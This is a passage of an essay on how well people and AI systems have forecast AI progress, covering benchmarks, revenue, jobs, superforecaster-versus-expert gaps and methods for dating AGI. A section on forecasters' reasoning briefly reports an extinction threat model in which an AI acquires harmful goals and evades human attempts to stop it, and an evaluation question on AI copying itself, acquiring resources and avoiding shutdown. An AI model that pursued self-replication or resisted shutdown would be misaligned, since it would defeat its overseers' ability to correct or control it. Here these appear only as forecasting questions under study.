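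Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project and sells superforecasters' work, rejected the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the superforecasters' score dates from a single exercise in July 2024. They worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although much of their accuracy comes from teamwork and updating. The AI systems have since answered different questions, so the institute adjusts statistically for difficulty, and it agrees that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Noise in the comparison also makes a significant difference harder to detect, so "indistinguishable" is weaker evidence of parity than it sounds.

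Another objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. When the institute showed GPT-4.5 current prediction-market prices, its forecasts correlated with them at 0.994, and about a fifth matched exactly. Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system relied heavily on market prices and did no better than the market, while superforecasters beat it. But using an existing good forecast is sensible, and interest rates are only one subject. The objection matters most for questions that no market covers.

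Metaculus avoids the problem of old human scores by running contests in which AI systems and its professional forecasters answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores of a team of leading AI systems against a team of professionals, where zero would be a tie.

| Season | AI team's score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
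| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in the last two seasons could easily be due to chance. Good Judgment wrote in July that the professionals were winning every season by a large margin, which was fair for early 2025 but not for 2026. The best human forecasters still have an edge, since four of the ten professionals finished the summer ahead of every individual AI system.

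These results would have been much harder to extrapolate than ForecastBench's. As of mid-2025, AI had fallen further behind over the last three seasons, and a line fitted to all four showed the same trend. But the scores were noisy. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% interval from −18.8 to 1 for the last quarter of 2024. ForecastBench's trend was more reliable because each round had hundreds of questions and the record included models from as early as 2023.

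In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, and now thinks they are close. De Neufville has since been working with a company that builds AI forecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says the open question is how well AI does on less common tasks, such as estimating how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in the fall of 2026 to replace the scores from 2024. Good Judgment wants a continuing contest instead, in which people can update their forecasts as the AI systems do.

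## Forecasts of AI's effects on business and the economy

Forecasters who expected fast AI progress have mostly predicted AI's test scores more accurately than those who expected little change. Their predictions about AI's effects outside the laboratory have been less accurate. Predictions that AI would soon replace whole professions failed, and people who follow AI closely overestimated how much the public would worry about it. But almost everyone, including those same people, underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow.

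### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of AI forecasting questions from Metaculus, with prize money. Some looked six months ahead and others more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear outcomes. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked whether the site's combined forecasts were biased in one direction.

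Overall they had not, but forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their forecasts of economic indicators, such as the stock market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, but the difference could be due to chance.

Prieto doubts that the measures other than tests tracked AI very well, and so is wary of concluding that AI improves at tests faster than it affects the world. One computing measure covered the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the top machines don't have the graphics chips that AI systems use. The number of papers published in six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. Most of the questions also resolved before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so we can learn little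 from the economic results about the years since.

The forecasts were not very accurate. They scored 0.70 on average, compared with 2.17 for all of the site's questions about quantities, on a scale where zero is no better than treating every value in the range as equally likely. When a forecast was too optimistic, the outcome fell below its 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, four times as many outcomes would have fallen between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th.

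### Radiologists and driverless cars

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He called it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. The economist Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected and that the argument seemed compelling.

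Ten years later, the United States has about 10% more radiologists, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay rose by 9% in 2025, to $571,000, and there were 7,469 open positions in May 2026. Hinton now says he was speaking only about image analysis. The Decoder reports that he also admits he was wrong about the timing, but not about the direction.

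Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over reading scans, which was within his expertise, from his advice to stop training radiologists, which also depended on how hospitals work. The prediction came true mainly on benchmarks. In 2017 the model CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and later products have beaten radiologists on hundreds of diseases in benchmark tests. But Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points when researchers try such tools on scans from other hospitals.

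Company leaders made similar predictions about driverless cars.

| | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, August 2016 | A "high-volume, fully autonomous" car in a commercial ride service in 2021 | Argo AI, Ford's self-driving partner, closed in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, co-founder of Lyft, September 2016 | Driverless cars would provide "the majority of Lyft rides within 5 years" | People still drive most Lyft cars |
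| Elon Musk of Tesla, April 2019 | "Over a million robotaxis on the road" in 2020 | Tesla began with a handful of cars in Austin in 2025, each with an employee on board |

Waymo, Google's sister company, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week by the spring of 2025. But Waymo expanded city by city, while the forecasts had assumed a national rollout.

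These examples are famous because they failed, just as solar panels and computer chips are famous because their trends lasted, so they can't be used to estimate how often such predictions fail. Carmakers also had an incentive to impress investors. None of these forecasts extended a measured trend in adoption. In 2016 there was no record of driverless rides to extrapolate, and the number of working radiologists was not falling.

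### Why better AI doesn't replace a job on schedule

A benchmark trend can show roughly when AI will be able to do a task. But a job contains many tasks, and employers can automate one only if regulators, insurers and customers accept it.

Radiologists at three hospitals studied in 2012 spent 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI did all of that work and the rest took as long as before, each radiologist could handle 1/(1 − 0.36), or about 1.56, times as many cases. Hospitals would then need fewer radiologists only if demand for scans grew by less than 56%. Demand could grow that much, because doctors order more scans when scans become faster and cheaper. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, one hospital's radiologists became 98% more productive at reading CT scans within a year. Americans' use of medical imaging rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and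 Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs.

The result depends heavily on the 36%. A reader of Mousa's article pointed out that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read images. If reading takes up 80% of a radiologist's time, automating it would let them handle five times as many cases, and demand is much less likely to keep up.

Rules and liability slow adoption further. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurers, pay for a reading only if a licensed physician makes the final interpretation. Many malpractice policies exclude diagnoses that software makes alone, because one fault could harm thousands of patients. Developers must get new approval whenever they retrain a model, so approved products lag behind the best models.

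Doctors may also use a tool differently in practice than in a trial. US regulators approved software for finding breast cancer on mammograms in 1998, after doctors did better with it in trials. By 2010 clinics used such software on about 74% of mammograms. But in a study of 43 clinics, the seven that adopted it performed 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. In 2018 Medicare stopped paying extra for it.

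Gans argues that we should be more confident about other jobs because radiologists kept theirs, which had seemed so exposed. This argument is only partly convincing. If licensing and insurance rules protected radiologists, their experience is weak evidence about programmers or translators, who have no such protection. Also, most of the past decade's tools could detect only one condition in one type of image. A more general system could remove some of the obstacles, though not the legal ones.

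### Revenue

A company's revenue counts only what customers have decided to pay for, so it already reflects the delays that make adoption hard to predict. A forecaster can therefore extend a revenue trend without guessing how AI models' test scores will translate into sales.

Respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast most benchmarks well but underestimated AI companies' revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Annualized revenue, or run rate, is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

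An outdated starting figure and an underestimate of growth contributed about equally to the error. The survey gave respondents a total of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow to 3.4 times the survey's figure, but it grew to 4.8 times Epoch AI's figure.

Extending the trend would have been somewhat more accurate. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue had grown 3.1-fold in 2024.

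| Forecast made at the end of 2024 | Revenue at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| No change | $6.4 billion |
| Median respondent | $16 billion |
| Same growth as in 2024 | $20 billion |
| Actual | $30.4 billion |

Forecasts for 2026 were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but Todd notes that they had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, which overestimated the pace of AI progress, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that point.

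The companies' own projections were also more cautious than the trend. Epoch AI fitted exponential curves to past revenue and found that OpenAI's was growing 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. OpenAI was reportedly budgeting for 2.2-fold growth in 2026, and Anthropic for fourfold at most. Anthropic began the year at $9 billion, so fourfold growth would have taken it to $36 billion by December and tenfold growth to $90 billion. Its run rate on October 31 was already about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Companies have good reason to give investors revenue targets they can meet, even though their leaders may be optimistic in public about what AI will do.

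Revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic seems to have slowed since the summer, although estimates of OpenAI's run rate conflict. Pritchard (2026), in *OpenAI's Run Rate Is Flat at $50 Billion, WSJ Reports*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* estimate of $50 billion at the end of November. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post from November 26, gives about $70 billion. Adding Anthropic's October figure brings the total to $131 or $151 billion. Growth at the 2025 rate would bring the two companies' total to about $141 billion by the end of 2026. Extending the faster pace of early 2026 gives $225 billion, which is also Todd's median forecast and now looks too high.

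These totals are approximate because the companies count sales through cloud providers differently. Anthropic counts the full price the customer pays, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

You and Bye offer two explanations for the fast revenue growth in 2026. Coding agents may have become good enough to sell widely around the end of 2025. That would cause a single burst of growth like the one after ChatGPT, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in a year and then only threefold. Alternatively, each new level of ability may open another market. In either case the trend has a limit, because revenue that kept tripling every year would equal today's world economy in about six years.

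### Public concern

Respondents to the same survey also forecast what percentage of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem at the end of 2025. The figure was about 0.4% when the survey opened. The median forecast was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%, so a forecast of no change would have been much closer. Some respondents expected more than 5% because they thought job losses and safety worries would attract attention.

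The question's wording favored the status quo, because people can worry a lot more about AI and still name the cost of living as the most important problem. Expecting fast AI progress did not necessarily lead to this error. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the project's staff, who expect very fast progress, did particularly well on this question compared with other respondents. The three had agreed to have their scores published, so they may not be typical.

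### What economists, AI experts and superforecasters expect

The largest comparison of forecasts about the wider economy is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper by the Forecasting Research Institute and academic economists. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 38 superforecasters between October 2025 and February 2026. About half of the AI experts worked at AI companies and half in policy research. Participants took eight hours on average to complete the survey.

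Respondents forecast the US economy without assuming any particular pace of AI progress, and also under slow, moderate and "rapid" progress. In the rapid scenario, by 2030 AI does most cognitive and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them now. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average, and the superforecasters gave it 13%. The table shows median forecasts. The participation rate, which is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in January 2025.

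| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Yearly growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Participation rate, 2030 | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| Participation rate, 2050 | 58% | 60% | 58% |
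| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 55% | 54% | 55% |

All three groups expected growth through 2029 to stay close to its recent average of 2.4%. But the economists also thought it more likely than not that AI would make at least "moderate" progress by 2030, enough to automate almost any freelance programming job that takes a person five days. They most often explained their growth forecasts by saying that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, and that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an aging population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

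The economists expect even rapid AI progress to raise growth only moderately. If we treat medians as averages, their answers imply growth of about 2.4% without rapid progress and 3.3% with it. An economist persuaded by the trend in AI ability to raise the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50% would then raise their growth forecast by only about 0.3 percentage points.

Economists also disagree with one another, more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about whether it will arrive. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the reverse in 2025. But if some respondents imagined a weaker AI than others when they read the rapid scenario, part of their apparent disagreement about economics is actually about how capable the AI would be.

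In the rapid scenario, the economists' median forecast implies about 10 million fewer jobs by 2050 because of AI. Yet they expect unemployment of only 6% that year, because people who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed. The AI experts expect 8%. None of the groups' medians is close to the 30% yearly economic growth that Davidson and others have discussed as a possible result of advanced AI.

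These forecasts come from 147 volunteers who finished the survey, about 3% of the 4,866 experts the researchers invited. Nobody can check the answers until at least 2030. Some economists also gave a wide range of outcomes for the rapid scenario.

### Output and jobs so far

Forecasts of little economic change have been accurate so far. Todd, who expects fast AI progress, wrote in October 2026 that AI had caused no large change in output or employment, as he and most other forecasters had predicted.

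Smaller effects on jobs are harder to judge. Karger and colleagues review the evidence up to early 2026. One US study found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. A Danish study found a similar decline, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted generative AI, so something else may have caused it. The US labor force participation rate had slipped to 62% by February 2026, which is over a third of the fall that economists expected by 2030, in about a fifth of the time. However, one monthly figure can't show whether AI contributed.

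Use of AI at work is growing faster than forecasters expected. Most members of the LEAP panel thought AI would assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7%. The economists' median forecast for 2030 was about 10% of work hours, up from 3.4% in 2024. If these figures measure the same thing, AI use would reach that 10% after another year or so of growth at the recent rate.

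Official statistics also miss some of the benefit because many people use AI for free. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to US consumers beyond what they paid for it, up from $112 billion in early 2025. The increase equals about 0.2% of US output, so including it would not change the general picture.

AI revenue can grow quickly while the economy grows at its ordinary rate because the industry is still small. According to an estimate cited by You and Bye, all generative AI brings in nearly $200 billion a year, or less than 0.2% of world output. If that revenue tripled in each of the next two years, it would be between 1 and 2% of output, and its effects would be much easier to see in national statistics.

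## Habit, knowledge or selection: what explains the gap

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the four AI outcomes that later happened, while AI experts gave them 24.6%. The superforecasters may have leaned toward the status quo out of habit, or they may have known less about AI. The experts who signed up may also have already tended to expect fast progress and happened to be right. Some evidence supports each explanation, but the four outcomes are too closely related to show how much each one contributed.

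### A slowly changing world

The fullest record of how superforecasters reason about AI is *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). It reports a follow-up study that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 22 people in April and May 2023. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants were skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The other 11 were concerned about AI, and most were safety researchers or generalist researchers who knew the subject well. For eight weeks the participants argued online and in video calls, where each had to summarize the other's view.

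The main question was whether AI would cause extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilization by 2100. The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited the public and political response to GPT-4, not the skeptics' arguments. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the lasting disagreement, because each side could list the other's best arguments fairly accurately.

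The skeptics were "somewhat anchored on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly", according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The concerned group started from the precedent that many large mammals died out after humans reached their continents. Both groups used reference classes but disagreed about which one fits AI.

The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, close to the concerned group's median of 88%. But the median skeptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, compared with 2045 for the median concerned participant. Skeptics pointed out that it takes time to build robots, put new technology to use and persuade people to give up what they already have.

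### Distrust of long arguments

The skeptics most often objected that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Someone must build a superintelligent system, it must acquire harmful goals, people must fail to stop it, and it must be able to kill even those in remote places. If there are five such steps, and each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

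Concerned participants thought survival also requires many things to go right, in which case the same numbers would give survival a 3% chance. The calculation therefore depends on what happens by default when a step fails.

Skeptics also objected that nobody can check these arguments against data, and one compared them to the fears about computers failing in the year 2000. They thought the arguments left out how people would react, since regulators and developers would probably respond to early signs of harm.

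The skeptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behavior would change their minds. One question was whether independent evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says the skeptics gave this about a 1% chance, but would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if it happened.

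A reader of the institute's summary suggested that the concerned group used long arguments because it had to explain why precedent would not hold, while people who expect continuity can point to the historical record. If so, the groups' different attitudes to long arguments partly result from their disagreement. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever has to make them.

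None of this explains the low benchmark forecasts very well, because predicting a higher test score doesn't take a long argument. The superforecasters' high forecasts for carbon capture are also evidence against a general habit of expecting little change. The two groups' forecasts of benchmark scores in 2030 hardly differed, according to a passage from the tournament's report quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023). If superforecasters had simply expected less change each year, the gap should have widened with time. However, scores can't exceed 100%, which pushes high forecasts closer together.

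A narrower habit of expecting AI to disappoint fits the benchmark forecasts better. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, recalls in the same article that many others suspected recent progress was hype. Skeptics also remembered technologies such as the internet, which had raised economic growth less than people predicted. McCluskey thinks this view is natural for someone who follows AI through headlines, since for 75 years AI had always seemed about 30 years away.

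McCluskey could not get the others to look closely enough at recent work to see why he disagreed. If he is right, habit and lack of knowledge reinforced each other, because forecasters who know little about a new technology have to rely on older technologies as a reference class.

### What the superforecasters knew

The clearest evidence that knowledge mattered comes from the MATH benchmark. Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50% just as the tournament's participants were making their first forecasts. The superforecasters' 95th percentile forecast for the 2024 score was only 55% in that round.

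That number makes sense only as a forecast from someone who had not heard about Minerva. It implies an eightfold improvement in two years over the earlier record of 7%, which is hardly a status-quo forecast, but almost no progress beyond the 50% that Minerva had already reached. The AI experts' first forecasts were much higher, possibly just because they already knew about Minerva when they made them.

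The superforecasters raised their forecasts once they knew about Minerva, but they still gave the eventual outcome less than half the probability that the experts did. Not knowing about Minerva therefore explains much of the initial gap, but not all of it. The experts may have better understood why Minerva did so well and whether the same methods would keep working. The remaining gap could also reflect habit.

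Forecasts of training costs follow a similar pattern. The superforecasters' median for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, and Karger recalls that the experts' was about $65 million. A leak in 2023 put the cost of GPT-4 at $63 million. But *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* shows that the two groups' ranges for yearly growth in spending overlapped heavily. The experts seem to have known more about what companies were already spending, without being much more willing to extend the trend.

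The skeptics in the 2023 study barely changed their forecasts after reading about AI risk and, in most cases, questioning specialists from organizations such as DeepMind. By 2026, after three more years of results, superforecasters on another panel had caught up with experts on several AI questions. This suggests that superforecasters had lacked convincing evidence more than familiarity with the arguments. The comparison is loose because the two studies had different participants and questions.

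General forecasting skill does not by itself lead to low AI forecasts, as some generalists who specialize in AI show. Eli Lifland became known as a generalist forecaster and belonged to the Samotsvety group before co-writing *AI 2027*. Several of the concerned participants in 2023 also had strong public track records on short-range questions.

Forecasters who are interested in AI don't always predict fast progress. Samotsvety's 2021 forecasts for the MATH benchmark, for example, were low. But generalists who choose to specialize in AI probably already expected a lot from it, so their forecasts don't show how the same knowledge would affect a typical superforecaster.

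### Who took part

The organizers looked for experts at university departments, company laboratories and organizations working on existential risk, and advertised through blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied. Analysts sorted them by publications and work history, and the organizers accepted 80, including 32 AI experts and 15 people who studied long-run risks in general. Karger calls them a convenience sample, meaning people who were available and interested rather than a representative group.

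Many of the experts already worked on the dangers they were forecasting. In the previous year, 44% of them had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

They were also more likely to have attended an effective altruism meetup, at 42% against 9%. We can work out how much attendance would have to matter to explain the whole gap. Suppose that attendees gave the AI outcomes an average probability of *a*, whichever group they were in, and everyone else gave them *b*:

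0.42*a* + 0.58*b* = 24.6%

0.09*a* + 0.91*b* = 9.7%

Solving for *a* and *b* gives about 51% for attendees and 6% for everyone else. If 60% of the AI experts had attended, instead of the 42% for experts in general, the answers would be 36% and 7%. Attendees would need to have given these outcomes five to nine times as much probability as other people did. That difference seems too large for attendance alone to explain the gap.

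The participants most and least worried about AI made similar short-term forecasts. Recruiting worried experts would therefore raise the tournament's estimates of extinction risk, but not necessarily its forecasts of test scores. Recruiting people who expected fast progress could raise the test-score forecasts, whether or not those people were worried.

Three superforecasters told Karger that they chose not to take part because they didn't think the risks were real and would rather spend their time on other things. The most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to join. Both kinds of absence would make the gap in the tournament smaller than the gap between superforecasters and experts in general. Karger is less concerned about the missing experts, because the tournament's estimates were close to those in earlier surveys.

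Pay and software can affect accuracy, but both groups in the tournament used the same platform and had the same financial incentives. Karger describes an experiment in which the institute divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups. One was paid for accuracy, one for predicting what superforecasters would say, and one had no incentive. The two paid groups were about equally accurate and did better than the third.

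Such differences are more useful for comparing one contest with another. For example, one participant recalls that Hypermind displayed the current record, which may have led less informed forecasters to make predictions closer to it.

Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the superforecasters' low forecasts either. They were much less likely than experts to drop out of the tournament, and in the 2023 study the median skeptic worked for 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. But McCluskey complained that the organizers asked everyone to concentrate on at least 15 of the 59 questions. That left little time to study AI, which matters most for people who start out knowing little about it.

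### How much four results can prove

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an outcome supports one forecaster over another. It is the probability the first forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the probability the second gave. The Forecasting Research Institute's published probabilities give ratios in the experts' favor of 2.3 for MATH, 3.5 for MMLU, 2.2 for QuALITY and 3.7 for the Mathematical Olympiad.

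If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply their ratios to get about 65 to 1. If one common cause drove them all, the four results would count as roughly one, and the ratio would be only between about 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. The last column below assumes that, before seeing the results, we thought each group equally likely to have the better forecasts.

| Assumption | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the experts' forecasts were better |
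|---|---|---|
| One common cause | 2.2 to 3.7 | 69–79% |
| One cause for the three benchmarks and another for the Olympiad | 8 to 13 | 89–93% |
| Four independent outcomes | 65 | 98% |

The first row is closest to the truth. The same general improvements in language models raised scores on all three benchmarks, and systems that solve Olympiad problems build on those models. Someone who learned in 2022 that the MATH score would be far higher than expected should also have raised their forecasts for the other two benchmarks and the Olympiad.

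Treating the four outcomes as independent is unrealistic, because it implies that the experts gave all four together a chance of only about 1 in 500. In a simple alternative, all four would happen if AI progress was fast, and none would if it was slow. If experts gave fast progress a 25% chance and superforecasters gave it 9%, those would also be their probabilities for all four outcomes together. The correct ratio between the two groups' probabilities would then be 2.8 to 1, while multiplying the ratios for the four outcomes would give about 60 to 1.

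The second row is possible because Olympiad success in 2025 also depended on newer reasoning methods. But those methods help with MATH problems too, so a ratio between 8 and 13 is probably too high, and I would not put it far above 4.

This kind of ratio also shows only which group was less wrong. The experts' median date for an Olympiad gold medal was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035, but AI reached that level in 2025.

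### Questions that could separate the explanations

Even a ratio of 65 to 1 would not show why the experts did better, because someone who always predicts fast AI progress will beat a more cautious forecaster whenever progress is fast, with or without special insight. The three explanations imply different results on other kinds of questions.

| Type of question | If habit explains the gap | If knowledge does | If selection does |
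|---|---|---|---|
| AI benchmarks, with everyone given the latest results and the reasons for them | Superforecasters stay lower | The gap mostly closes | Experts stay higher |
| Fast-growing quantities outside AI, with the past data provided | Superforecasters forecast too low | Little difference | Little difference |
| Parts of AI where progress turns out to be slow | Superforecasters do better | Experts do better | Experts forecast too high |

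The tournament provides only a little of this evidence. The MATH gap narrowed after the news about Minerva spread, as we would expect if knowledge mattered, but it did not close. The published AI results include no clear case of slow progress, so we can't tell from them whether the experts would have recognized one.

Varied questions also provide more evidence per question, because their results are less correlated. As a rough guide, *n* questions whose results have a pairwise correlation of *ρ* provide as much evidence as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent questions. Four questions with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent questions, while twenty with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about 7. A better test would therefore cover robotics, business adoption, costs and regulation as well as test scores, and spread the questions over several years.

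The tournament's 2030 questions will add some of this variety. They include the share of people in rich countries who work or are looking for work, and the share of US output that comes from software and information services. AI could advance quickly without much change in either, so a forecaster who expects fast progress everywhere could score poorly on them.

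## How the two habits lead to different dates for AGI

If we knew only that 70 years of AI research had not produced AGI, a standard base-rate rule would give even odds of AGI by 2097. The AI Futures Project, which extends measured trends, gives roughly even odds by the end of 2027. Most other published forecasts fall between these dates. Much of the difference comes from the further assumptions that both methods need to produce a date.

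### Seventy years without AGI

People usually date AI research from a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. After *n* = 70 years without AGI, Laplace's rule, *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1), gives a chance of 10/81, or about 12%, that it arrives in the next *m* = 10 years. If the count starts in 2012 instead, when the kind of neural network behind today's systems began to win image-recognition contests, the chance is 10/25, or 40%, and it reaches 50% for AGI by 2041.

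The rule also gives even odds of AGI within a year of the workshop. Davidson (2021) avoided this in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* by using a lower starting value. The priors are "semi-informative" because they use general facts about research and technology but ignore how close to AGI current systems seem. Davidson settled on a first-year chance of about 1 in 300, based on reference classes such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. The chance over the next *m* years is then *m*/(*n* + *m* + 299), which for the ten years from 2026 is 10/379, or 2.6%.

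Davidson's other change was to measure the effort to develop AGI by more than calendar years. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) describes his framework, which treats developing AGI as a series of trials, each of which may succeed. A trial can be a year, a fixed percentage increase in all the research done so far, or a fixed percentage increase in the computing power available for training. When a field is growing unusually fast, one year contains many trials of the last two kinds.

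Suppose the total amount of AI research grew by 5% a year until 2012 and by 25% a year after that. The total doubled 3.9 times in the first period and 4.5 times in the second, and at the recent rate it will double another 3.2 times in the next ten years. If we apply the continuous version of Laplace's rule to doublings, the chance of AGI in those ten years is 3.2/(8.4 + 3.2), or 28%. If we apply the rule to years instead, the chance is 12.5%.

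Davidson estimated the chance of AGI by 2036, looking ahead from 2020. Laplace's rule gave 20%. Assuming a lower chance of AGI in the first year cut this to about 4%. Counting research instead of years raised it to about 8%, and counting computing power raised it further. Davidson's overall estimate was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

A forecaster who uses this method would give the same answer whether today's AI systems were proving famous conjectures or failing at arithmetic, as long as research and computing had grown by the same amount. The answer is therefore a starting point, which still needs adjusting for what the systems can do.

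In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance of AGI by 2030, and the experts gave 9%. Laplace's rule gave about 11% at the time, which is close to the experts' answer. Davidson's method refines that rule, and when it counts years and starts with a 1 in 300 chance, it gave about 2%, which is close to the superforecasters' answer.

### From a trend to a date

A trend modeller has to decide how far a trend must go to reach AGI or an earlier milestone. The AI Futures Project's first milestone is the Automated Coder, which an AI company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

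The project originally placed this milestone on METR's time-horizon scale. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) set the threshold at a one-year horizon with an 80% success rate and used doubling times of 4 to 4.5 months. The table shows how much these choices matter, starting from the 80% horizon of 3.1 hours that METR reported in May 2026 and counting a work year as 2,000 hours.

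| Threshold | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | 4 months at first, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work month | September 2029 | April 2028 | November 2027 |
| One work year | October 2031 | June 2029 | June 2028 |
| Ten work years | September 2033 | July 2030 | October 2028 |

With a constant four-month doubling time, raising the threshold from one year to ten delays the date by 13 months. If doublings get shorter, the delay is only about four months. Forecasters who expect acceleration can therefore name a year without setting a precise threshold.

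The project's own, more complicated model estimates how much effective computing power the milestone requires and how fast that power will grow, and it accounts for AI speeding up that growth. Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first-quarter update. But a reader got 2042 from the December 2025 version after switching off the assumption that later doublings of the horizon come more easily. That is much later than the dates in the table, probably because the model ties the horizon to computing power, whose growth the project expects to slow.

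By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had become less satisfied with using time horizons to locate the milestone and began using alternatives, including how much AI speeds up programmers and how much revenue AI earns.

### Feedback from AI research

The other major assumption is how much progress speeds up when AI does AI research. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* notes that only thousands of people work on the most advanced systems, while companies could run the equivalent of millions of AI researchers. Progress can then speed up or slow down, depending on how quickly further improvements get harder. Suppose that each doubling of AI ability doubles the amount of research done per month, and each doubling requires *k* times as much research as the one before. Each doubling then takes *k*/2 times as long as the last. If *k* is 1.8, each takes 10% less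 time, as in the last column of the table. If *k* is 2.2, each takes 10% longer, and progress slows even though AI is doing more research than ever.

Much therefore depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find, and on how many experiments can be run, because a million AI researchers would still have to share a limited number of chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether the loop would accelerate even if the supply of computing power stopped growing. He thinks the evidence from Anthropic, discussed next, strongly supports earlier dates for automating AI research, but only moderately supports a runaway acceleration afterward.

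### The November 2026 update

In its November report, METR attributed perhaps 80% of the recent speedup at Anthropic to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI's contribution was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4% in the most aggressive version of their model.

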